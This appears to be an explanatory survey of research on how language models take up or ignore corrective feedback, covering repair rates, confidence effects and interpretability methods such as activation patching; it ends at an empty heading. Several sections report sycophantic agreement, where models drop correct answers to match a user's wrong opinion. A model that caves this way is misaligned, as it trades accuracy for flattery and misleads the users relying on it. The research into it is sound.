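# Where language models ignore or integrate corrective feedback

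## Corrective feedback and its path through a transformer

Corrective feedback is text in a language model's context indicating that an earlier output was wrong, with or without explaining why or giving the right answer. The context is everything the model receives as input, including instructions, the conversation so far, and tool results. People correct chatbots in conversation, and software that runs models as agents corrects them automatically by passing back failed tests and error messages. Models often fix their answers after feedback, but they also often repeat the mistake, and sometimes they drop a right answer because someone objected to it. Researchers have measured how often each outcome occurs and have begun to look for where in the network a correction takes effect or is lost.

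In an invented exchange, a user asks which planet has the shortest day and offers four options: (A) Saturn, (B) Jupiter, (C) Neptune, (D) Earth. The model answers (A). The user writes, "That's wrong. The answer is (B)." The model apologises and answers (A) again. The user was right, since Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours and Saturn takes a little over ten and a half. The apology doesn't show that the correction affected the answer. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged the answers of several small open models. One of them, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80% of its replies with a concession but changed far fewer of its answers.

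### Kinds of feedback

The correction in the example comes from a user, but feedback can also come from other sources. The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) separates a model's feedback on its own output from feedback that comes from other models, tools, knowledge sources or evaluation metrics. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) adds human feedback and ground-truth answers to the external sources. In the example, a search tool could return the two rotation periods, a second model could review the answer, or the same model could be prompted to check its own work. The network receives all of these as text in one sequence, distinguished by their wording and by markers for who is speaking. A self-critique comes from the same weights that produced the mistake, so it may repeat the mistake.

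Corrections also differ in how much information they give. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in good responses and wrote feedback at three levels of detail. For the planet question, these would be "The answer is (B)", "You have Saturn's rotation period wrong" and "That's wrong". More detailed feedback helped more, raising the share of errors a small model repaired by about 32, 17 and 10 percentage points respectively, compared with no feedback. A model can comply with "The answer is (B)" by copying the letter, but after "That's wrong" it still has to choose among three options. For this reason, the experiments in *Feedback Friction* (2025) left the answer out of even their most detailed feedback, which a stronger model wrote.

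Content-free pushback, such as "Are you sure?", expresses doubt without proposing an alternative. It seems to work differently inside the network from pushback that states an answer. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the two act through largely different components. In real conversations, feedback can be even less explicit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' categories of negative user feedback include requests for clarification, as well as repeated or rephrased questions, which only imply a correction.

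A correction can be right, wrong, or partly right. "No, it's Neptune" correctly rejects Saturn but proposes another wrong planet. Some sources are more reliable than others (a failed test nearly always reflects a real mismatch between the code and the test), but the network receives no separate input marking which corrections are true. It has to infer that from the text and from what it learned in training.

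### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the standard design, which starts by cutting the text into tokens: words, fragments of words, punctuation marks. Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace a vector. It adds to it:

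$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what its MLP adds. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, in which what one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

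An attention head brings in information from other positions. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones,

$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ settle where the head attends. Position $i$ supplies a query, every available position $j$ supplies a key, and a close match between them earns a large weight. The matrix $W_{OV}$ settles what the head then copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable, which matters a good deal for corrections. A head may put most of its weight on the user's "(B)" and copy only the fact that the user was speaking. Another head may be good at copying letters and take the letter from the model's own earlier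 "(A)".

The MLP in each layer works on one position at a time. It transforms what is already there and can add knowledge from training. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models complete factual sentences and found that early MLPs added much of the knowledge. By the later layers, the vector at the end of "Iron Man" pointed to words like "Marvel" and "Stark". In the planet question, MLPs could add what the model has learned about Saturn, including anything it has learned wrongly.

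After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The residual stream is a sum, so each score is too, apart from a normalisation step. For the second answer in the example, some components pushed towards "B" because of the correction, and others pushed towards "A" because of the earlier answer or what the model learned about Saturn in training. The total push towards "A" was larger.

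### The route from the correction to the new answer

A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The keys and values of past tokens therefore never change, so software can store and reuse them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. When the user objects to the model's first answer, the vectors at the original "(A)" stay the same and are still available for copying.

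The correction enters as new vectors at new positions. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions, since MLPs process each position separately. The correction can therefore affect the second answer only if heads at later positions attend to it and copy something useful. Blocking attention between positions can have a large effect. When Geva and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the subject of a factual sentence, over a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's answer fell by up to 60%.

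Information from the correction can reach the final position through intermediate positions. An attention head at the marker that closes the user's turn may copy "(B)", and the final position may then read it from the marker without attending to the correction itself. The tokens in the model's own reply provide more intermediate positions. One model that Lee tested corrected 43% of its wrong answers when it had room for 1,024 tokens before its final answer, compared with 12% when it had room for 96.

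Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, are hybrids that replace most attention layers with "linear attention" layers, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size state carried from token to token. This gives a correction a second route to later tokens, though information still flows only forwards. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that on a simple lookup task the linear layers built the query and an ordinary attention layer used it to fetch the value.

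### Reading, representing and acting failures

Suppose the model has just answered (A) for the second time. There are at least three places where the correction could have failed.

In a reading failure, information from the correction does not reach the positions where the network computes the next answer. The attention heads at those positions attend mostly to the question, the options and the old "(A)", or they attend to the correction but copy nothing relevant from it. Changing the user's "(B)" to "(C)" would barely change the residual stream at the final position.

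In a representing failure, the information arrives but the network does not turn it into a usable state, such as "my answer was wrong" or "the answer is B". Changing the letter would now change the residual stream, but the stream might encode only that the user mentioned a letter and disapproved of something. Later layers could not use this information because nothing links the disapproval to option (A).

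In an acting failure, the network has a usable internal state, but its output does not follow that state. For example, the network encodes that the answer is B but still scores "A" higher.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, found something close to an acting failure in a task without any corrections. They gave small models one value for a first key and another for a second, with hundreds of filler tokens in between, and asked for the first value. On trials where Qwen2.5-3B named the wrong value, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the network's activations) recovered the right one from the final layer 74% of the time, against about 2% by chance. They express the gap as a ratio,

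$$\eta = \frac{I(V;Y)}{I(V;H)}$$

where $V$ is the right value, $H$ the network's internal state, $Y$ the model's choice, and $I$ the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another. An acting failure has a large denominator and a small ratio. In a reading failure the denominator is itself small. The ratio is less help with representing failures, because mutual information counts any trace of the right value, including traces in a form that later layers cannot use. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, make the same point about probes: finding information in a layer does not show that the model uses it.

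The three failures look alike in a transcript. *Seq@K* (2026) describes two coding models that received the same task and the same report of a failed test. The test called a function named `any_account_below_zero`, which the task didn't mention. Sonnet 4.6 fixed its code. Qwen3 Coder Flash had named its function `below_zero`, and none of its revisions defined the name in the report. The transcript doesn't show whether that name failed to reach the positions where the model wrote its new code, or reached them but wasn't identified as the fault. The wording of the feedback, which asked for a fix to "the general logic", could explain the second possibility.

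One way to find the stage that fails is to supply its output to the model and see whether the error goes away. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) does this from outside the network, for assistants that remember a user's pollen allergy and still suggest a spring picnic in a field. The experimenters first insert the old conversation that mentions the allergy, then a plain statement of it. If the assistant fails even with the plain statement, the problem is in applying the information. Activation patching, the logit lens and probes allow comparable checks inside the network.

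The three stages are an analyst's division, and a real network need not follow them. Chen and colleagues did find some order in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where a user's stated opinion reached the final position several layers before the answer formed. But later layers can compensate for damage to an earlier stage. When Zeng and colleagues disabled the layers that built the query in one hybrid model, the weight that the fetching layer gave to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, yet the model still answered every question correctly. The stages can also be hard to tell apart. Karim and colleagues nearly eliminated the errors that looked like acting failures by restating the right value closer to the question. At a distance of 1,024 tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. If making the value easier to read fixes an apparent acting failure, then classifying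 the error that way depends as much on the test as on the network.

### Right and wrong corrections

In the reverse case, the model correctly answers (B), the user insists on (A), and the model switches to (A). The correction got all the way through and produced an error. Researchers use the term "sycophantic agreement" for dropping a correct answer to match a user's wrong opinion. A model should follow right corrections and resist wrong ones, so a change that makes it take up more corrections is not automatically an improvement.

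Lee puts this into a formula. Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model first answers correctly, $c$ the share of its wrong answers that it repairs after a challenge, and $k$ the share of its right answers that it abandons. Challenging every answer changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

which is positive only when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. Qwen3-4B, with long replies on a general-knowledge test, had $a = 66\%$, $c = 43.2\%$ and $k = 13.6\%$. It gained 14.7 points from repairs, lost 9.0 to caving, and came out 5.7 ahead. With the same $c$ and $k$, a model that started above 76% would have lost accuracy. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers meet the same challenge. A test suite that complains only about faulty code removes most of the second term, and there more uptake really is better.

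Raising $c$ without raising $k$ is hard. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to the unanimous opinion of several other models, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Prompts that called for an immediate answer made the models better at resisting wrong opinions only by making them worse at accepting right ones. Asking the models to reason first improved both, but only on subjects where they could reliably derive the answer themselves.

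The asymmetry also affects what evidence from inside networks can show. Chen and colleagues, for example, kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user stated a wrong opinion, so their work traces the route of a wrong correction that succeeded. A right correction that the model ignores may fail somewhere along the same route or somewhere else.

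## How often models use feedback and how often they do not

Models leave some of their errors uncorrected even when they receive very good feedback. How many remain depends on the model, the task and what the feedback contains.

### Repair under near-perfect feedback

*Feedback Friction* tried to eliminate bad feedback. Five solver models (three from the Llama family, plus Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking) worked on nine tasks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science, trivia and long multiplication. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini received the question, the correct answer, a worked solution if the dataset had one, and the history of earlier attempts. It then wrote an explanation of the mistake, and a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds.

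Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target accuracy, which is the score a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15–25% below the target on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA's science questions. The models retried only their wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall, and the experiment doesn't show how often they would change a right answer.

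To check whether faulty feedback explained the failures, another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two Claude variants never solved. It attributed between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task, to the solver not following sound feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels on a sample. On MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, it attributed about 30% of the unsolved problems to faulty feedback.

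"Not following feedback" is a loose category. In one of the paper's examples, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The model is then asked to review the historical timeline and find the crop that really came first, but no crop is named, so the feedback gives it very little to use beyond "not wheat". The model answers wheat again and cites Norman Borlaug's high-yielding varieties. That answer would be consistent with many histories of the period.

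These solvers are more than a year old, and newer models do better when the feedback lists each failure. *Seq@K* gave seven of them the verdict on every rubric item in AdvancedIF, an instruction-following benchmark. With this feedback, they completed 93% to 100% of the tasks within five attempts, compared with 50% to 83% in five independent attempts. Part of that gain comes from seeing the grader's criteria. On CLBench DKR, which tests reasoning with specialist knowledge supplied in the prompt, the best model reached only 50% after five attempts with a critic's help.

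### How much the feedback itself adds

A second attempt can succeed without any feedback, so the repair rate alone overstates what the feedback did. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore had each model improve the same faulty response with the feedback and, separately, without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted faults with feedback and 86.3% without. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the paper reports 77.9% and 42.7% in its text but 80.8% and 49.2% in its tables.

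The small model gained far more in percentage points, but it also had more faults to fix. Feedback removed about two thirds of the faults that would otherwise have remained for the large model, and a little over three fifths for the small one.

Feedback from real conversations also raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable than those for the planted faults because a model judged whether each revision had dealt with the feedback. Its agreement with human annotators was high for the planted faults (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but low for the real ones (0.24).

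Asking a judge model which of two revisions is better overall can hide a correction that worked. Some earlier work used this measure and concluded that user feedback hardly helped. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at the planted faults that the large model had fixed only with feedback. Their judge tended to reward style, and it preferred the fixed response in just 54.6% of those cases.

Like the small model, the large model gained less from vaguer feedback. Its gain was about 9 points when the feedback included the fix, 6 when it identified the problem and 3 when it was only "wrong". For one type of fault, a swapped cause and effect, the repair rate was lower after only "wrong" (79.6%) than after no feedback (84.8%), though this difference could be chance.

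*Seq@K* found a sharper drop on CLBench DKR. It took the requirements that a model's first attempt had failed and counted how many of them the best later attempt met:

| What the model received before retrying | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing (independent attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict of failure | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that had not seen the rubric | 36.8% |
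| A critique from a model that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

On this benchmark, a critique written without knowledge of the rubric helped no more than another try. In coding, however, telling Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 points over independent attempts, probably because it could find the fault itself. The same message changed the results of DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash by at most 3.3 points.

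### When the model learns only that it was wrong

A model that revises its own work has to notice the error and then find a better answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, separated these two steps using 709 four-option mathematics questions from the MalAlgoQA dataset. When the models simply reconsidered their answers, they changed wrong ones roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect errors, but their accuracy barely changed.

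In the paper's next experiment, oracle-guided revision, the prompt indicated whether the model's first answer was correct. If it was wrong, the prompt also included an instruction to reconsider, but not the right option. The model no longer had to detect the error, so any remaining failure came from how it used the feedback. A model that ruled out its first answer and guessed among the other three would be right 33.3% of the time.

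DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, which matches the rate expected from guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17.1% and 16.8%, about half that rate.

There are at least two ways to fall below the guessing rate. Suppose a model repeats the rejected answer with probability $r$ and otherwise guesses evenly among the remaining options. Its recovery rate is then

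$$R = \frac{1-r}{3}$$

and $r = 0.5$ gives 16.7%, very close to the two lowest results. But a model that always dropped the rejected answer could score the same if it tended to move to another tempting wrong option. Questions that a model has already missed probably contain more of these than usual. The recovery rate doesn't distinguish stubbornness from a bad second choice.

So the experiment separates correction from detection, but correction still combines taking in the verdict, ruling out the old option and knowing enough mathematics to choose well among the rest. The experiment also covers only models from 2024 and early 2025. Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, but only on revision without a verdict, where both lost a little accuracy.

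### What unsuccessful revisions look like

Models sometimes repeat an answer that has just failed. On two coding benchmarks in *Seq@K*, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the failed attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The repetition was milder in *Feedback Friction*, where solvers often kept returning to the same one or two multiple-choice options when they could have worked by elimination.

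Other revisions change something but leave the criticized error in place. One *Seq@K* task instructs the model to advise on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. When a user asks whether AI has made painting irrelevant, GPT-5.2 answers, then receives feedback that it should have declined. In all four revisions, it still argues about painting and mostly just changes the job it recommends, from live event painting to pet portraits to commissions.

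The experimenters had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that preceded them. It classified 22% as addressing none of the feedback, 34% as addressing some of it and 44% as addressing all of it. A second model gave the same classification for 80% of a sample, so these shares are approximate.

Revisions that addressed all of the feedback still often failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened mostly on the two benchmarks where an answer has to satisfy many requirements, and less often in coding. If feedback use is measured by success rate, these revisions count as failures to use feedback, even though the model did what the feedback asked.

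### Confidence and the pull of the first answer

*Feedback Friction* looked for traits that predict which errors persist despite feedback. Neither how well known a subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views, nor how many reasoning steps a problem needed made a consistent difference. Different models kept failing on different questions. Making the sampling more random in each round helped little. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those the model had already tried helped more, but the model still fell short of the target.

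The finding on confidence changed between versions of *Feedback Friction*. The first version measured confidence by the average probability of the tokens in the model's first answer, found no significant correlation with later accuracy, and ruled out overconfidence. The version in the NeurIPS 2025 proceedings uses semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it answers the same question repeatedly. Confidence measured this way does predict resistance to feedback, so models tend to keep the answers they give consistently.

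Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) examined confidence more directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. Their main subject, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, and they measured its confidence from the logits. A second prompt then gave Gemma another model's answer and stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The other model was fictional, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They also varied whether the second prompt showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

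The model was much less likely to change its first answer when it could see that answer. Across all kinds of advice, the final choice differed from the first in 13.1% of cases when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

Yet the model also gave disagreement too much weight. For an ideal Bayesian observer with confidence $p$ in its first answer, disagreement from an adviser of accuracy $q$ should lower that confidence to

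$$p' = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.7$, this gives about 0.63, so the observer should keep its answer. It should switch only when $p$ is below $q$. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma responded to opposing advice by lowering its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under this rule. An adviser with 50% accuracy should have no effect, since its advice is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma switched more often than not when its initial confidence was below about 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, that threshold was 0.96. When the advice supported its first answer, Gemma changed its confidence by close to the right amount.

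These two biases have opposite effects, which may be why the same model can seem to resist correction in one exchange and readily accept it in the next. In an ordinary conversation, the model's earlier answer stays in the context unless someone edits it directly, as with in-place feedback. An agent's context also accumulates its failed tool calls.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying the visible answer. In an easy task about even numbers, they sometimes replaced its right answer with a wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was still processing the question. Its tendency to keep the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, in which models miss errors in their own output that they would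 correct in someone else's. GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep answers they could see, but a small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

### Information that agents find and leave unused

Agents can also ignore useful information that isn't presented as a correction. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file called `solution.sh` in the working directory. The file appeared in the output of the agents' commands in 79–81% of runs, but agents opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in only 37–50%. In AppWorld, where agents manage email and calendars through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". Agents saw this text in more than 90%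 of runs but called the command in fewer than 7%.

The agents could use a solution when it was more prominent. Their success rate rose substantially when the experimenters put it in the user's prompt or in the agent's first reasoning step. On Terminal-Bench, raising the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b from low to high also increased its use of the solutions it had found, from about 18% to 46%. On a software benchmark, agents used the solutions they found less often when they had a dedicated file-editing tool, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

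The experimenters also had a judge model check the reasoning after each discovery for signs that the agent suspected a trap, and it found none. The reasoning usually didn't mention the solution. The discovery may still have influenced the agents, since a written reasoning trace can be incomplete.

### Why behaviour does not locate the failure

Engländer and colleagues' result could be a failure of reading, representing or acting. It looks like a reading failure because the information was in the context and the agent carried on as if it were not. In a representing failure, the network would have encoded the file name without connecting it to the task. In an acting failure, it would have registered that the file was useful but followed a habitual sequence of commands anyway. Moving the solution into the prompt doesn't show which failure occurred, because it both makes the solution easier to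 read and marks it as something the user wants the agent to consider.

The link between confidence and resistance is just as ambiguous. A model that strongly favours option A might attend less to the correction. Or it might process every correction equally well, but shift too little towards B to overcome a large initial preference for A. Either would produce the pattern that *Feedback Friction* reports. A model that recovers fewer answers than guessing would might also have used the verdict properly but lacked the knowledge to pick the right option.

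A transcript can sometimes help narrow down why a model failed to apply a correction. In the coding example with the undefined function `any_account_below_zero`, Qwen3 Coder Flash remarked on the mismatched names in its fourth attempt, called the mismatch a copy-paste error in the task, and then kept the old name. The correction evidently affected the model's explanation, so the model is unlikely to have missed it completely. But the remark doesn't show whether the network ever represented "my function needs a different name" while it was writing the code. Finding out would require examining or changing the activations at those positions, and the first version of *Feedback Friction* ends by recommending causal interventions of this kind.

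## The tests that locate a failure inside the network

Some tests, such as inspecting attention weights, the logit lens and probes, only read the network's activations. They can show that information is available at a certain layer and position. Other tests, most commonly activation patching, alter an activation during a run and measure how the answer changes, which helps establish whether the network uses that information.

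### Activation patching step by step

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method as three runs of one model. The first run processes a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations. The second processes a similar prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and records the output. The third repeats the second prompt but overwrites one activation with its stored value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced activation carried enough information about the tower to change the answer. Repeating the third run for each layer, position or attention head shows where that information affects the answer.

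Activation patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing the English prompt "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian version would locate where the model stores the language, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" would locate where it stores the landmark.

Take the reverse planet case, in which the model gives up its correct (B) for the user's (A). The plain run has no user opinion and the target run has one. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of "B" minus the logit of "A". Chen and colleagues copy a state from the plain run into the target run and compute the normalised logit difference:

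$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose $\Delta$ is +4 in the plain run, −2 in the target run and +1 after the patch. The result is $(1+2)/(4+2) = 0.5$, so the patch undid half of the shift that the user's opinion caused. A value of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. Counting right answers would be cruder, because this patch would count as a complete success, since +1 is enough for the model to answer "B", and a patch that reached −0.5 would count as a complete failure.

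The logit difference also has a weakness. A patch that simply damages the network, so that it no longer prefers either letter, brings $\Delta$ to 0 and scores $2/6$, or 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two logits separately. The problem with probabilities is that they can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda worked with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Two of its heads are known to push against the right name. With the altered prompt, the right name already had a probability of only 0.03, so such a head could lower it only slightly, and the probability metric missed one of the two.

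The results also depend on how the prompt is altered. Some researchers add random noise to the key words instead of swapping them. When Zhang and Nanda used noise in a test of factual recall, the peaks in their map were two to five times as high as with swapped words. The noise may have disrupted the mechanism under study. In the name task, the heads that copy the right name normally put 0.58 of their attention on it, but under noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Patching several neighbouring layers at once also exaggerated the peaks, which in one set of tests were 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

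### Restoring, breaking and the level of detail

Copying a state from a run with the desired behaviour into a run without it tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the original state was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show why the two tests can give different results. Suppose one head carries "that's wrong" to the final position, another carries "(B)", and the model needs both to change its answer. Restoring either head alone has no effect, but breaking either one prevents the change. If two heads each carry the whole correction instead, restoring one is enough, but breaking one has no effect. Patching in only one direction can therefore miss a component that matters.

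Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the whole residual stream at one layer and position first, then individual heads, and finally paths between two components. A correction is spread over many tokens, so patching a single position may not be enough. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) illustrates this with prompts that describe a simulated user. Patching a single token at one layer transferred nothing, but replacing the stored keys and values for a whole stretch of the description, across all layers, completely closed the median gap in all five models.

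Researchers can also intervene on attention patterns alone, leaving the content at each position unchanged. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) made selected heads spread their attention evenly over all available positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, instead patched a state while freezing every later attention pattern. The part of the patch's effect that disappears under freezing is the part that worked by changing where later heads attend. When a user corrects the model, interventions like these can distinguish a head that attends to the wrong place from one that attends to the user's "(B)" but copies nothing useful.

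### Choosing a comparison for a correction

The feedback "That's wrong. The answer is (B)." adds another turn, disapproval and a letter all at once. The comparison prompt determines which of these a patch can trace.

| Comparison | Example | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | The conversation before the user's objection | The extra turn, the disapproval and the letter |
| Neutral feedback of equal length | "That's noted. My seat is (B)." | The corrective meaning, with the turn and the letter held constant |
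| Reversed feedback | "That's right. The answer is (A)." | The verdict and the letter |

Removing the feedback shifts every later token to a new position. In their two-turn experiments, Chen and colleagues therefore patched only the last token, where the model was about to give its answer in both runs. Replacing the feedback with other feedback of the same token length allows comparisons at every position. Changing only "(B)" to "(C)" narrows the test further, to the effect of the letter.

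To separate the effect of an opinion from the ordinary process of choosing a letter, Chen and colleagues also made a version of each question that contained no opinion and swapped the labels of two options, which changed the correct letter. A component that matters in both comparisons probably helps select answers in general.

When a model ignores a correction, it answers (A) with or without the feedback, so the two runs may differ too little to measure a patch's effect reliably. If $\Delta$ is −2.2 without feedback and −2 with it, the difference is only 0.2, and a random change of 0.1 would count as half of the effect. The experimenter therefore needs a donor run in which the same model accepts the correction. Rewording the feedback may produce one, as may hiding the model's first answer, which made Gemma much more likely to change its answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. The donor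 run should otherwise match the failed run as closely as possible, because any other difference could also explain the patch's effect.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Each exact patch requires another run of the model, which becomes expensive with thousands of components and many prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from one backward pass, the computation that gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. If $M$ is the metric, $a$ an activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make to it, the exact effect and the estimate are

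$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

The estimate assumes that the network's response is linear. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearity in the rest of the network. The largest missing term is usually $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, and they compute it with a second backward pass. For the name task in Llama-3.1-8B, adding this term reduced the error on the five most important components from 19.8% to 8.4%, and splitting the correction into five steps reduced it to 3.5%.

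The improvement varies across models and tasks. On a factual task in Gemma-2-9B, the error stayed near 57% even with five steps. In Pythia-410M, the single-step correction raised the error on the name task from 22% to 47%, and it took five steps to bring it down to 18%. Zhang and Wang also treat a high ratio of the missing term to the original estimate as a warning sign, with a threshold of 0.3. One head in GPT-2 had a ratio of 1.32. It ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

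Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead patch a small sample of components exactly and shift the other estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates exactly. They also used errors measured on earlier prompts to correct averages over new prompts, which cut the error by 75% to 79% on a factual task but increased it by 52% for one model on the name task.

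Zhang and Wang's method has so far dealt with single-token changes, but a correction is usually at least a sentence long. For feedback, attribution patching is best used to shortlist components, which the experimenter can then patch exactly.

### Compensation by other components

Disabling a component can understate its importance because other components may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed the output of one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have led it to develop backups. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that work at about 0.7 of the lost contribution, so a head that had added 1 to the logit would appear to add only 0.3.

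*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that, for many heads in later layers, the network partly compensates when the head is removed. Some of this compensation comes from heads that normally oppose the answer. In the name task, *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation to two such heads, which opposed the right name less once the heads promoting it were removed. So the model may have been using a head that reads the correction even if removing that head has little effect. Removing several candidate heads together, or restoring them one at a time in a failed run, gives a better test.

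### The subspace illusion

A head or layer carries many kinds of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction within its state, such as a direction that might represent "my answer was wrong". Patching a single direction can change the answer through a route that the network does not normally use.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains the problem with a network of three hidden units that outputs its own input. The first unit carries the input to the output. The second has the same value but no connection to the output. The third is 0 for every input, but its output weight is 2. With an input of 1, the units hold (1, 1, 0) and the output is 1. Patching along the sum of the second and third units, using a run with an input of −1, changes the units to (1, 0, −1) and the output to $1 - 2 = -1$. This is the output expected for an input of −1, yet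 the first unit, which normally determines the output, hasn't changed.

Methods that search for a direction by rewarding a large effect are especially prone to this kind of error. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, a learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire state that contained it. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. Training the direction to match the effect the network itself produces removed most of the excess. Patching the whole state is therefore a useful check. If this has much less effect than patching the supposed "my answer was wrong" direction, the extra effect needs another explanation.

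It is less clear how often patches succeed through unused pathways in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave four models extra pathways that stayed inactive on all the test prompts. When these pathways activated individual units abnormally, 81% to 100% of the successful learned patches on a pronoun task depended mostly on them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed that kind of abnormal activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only for a search that excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The test for abnormal activity can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range, so the low figures don't rule out successes through unused pathways.

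### The logit lens and the tuned lens

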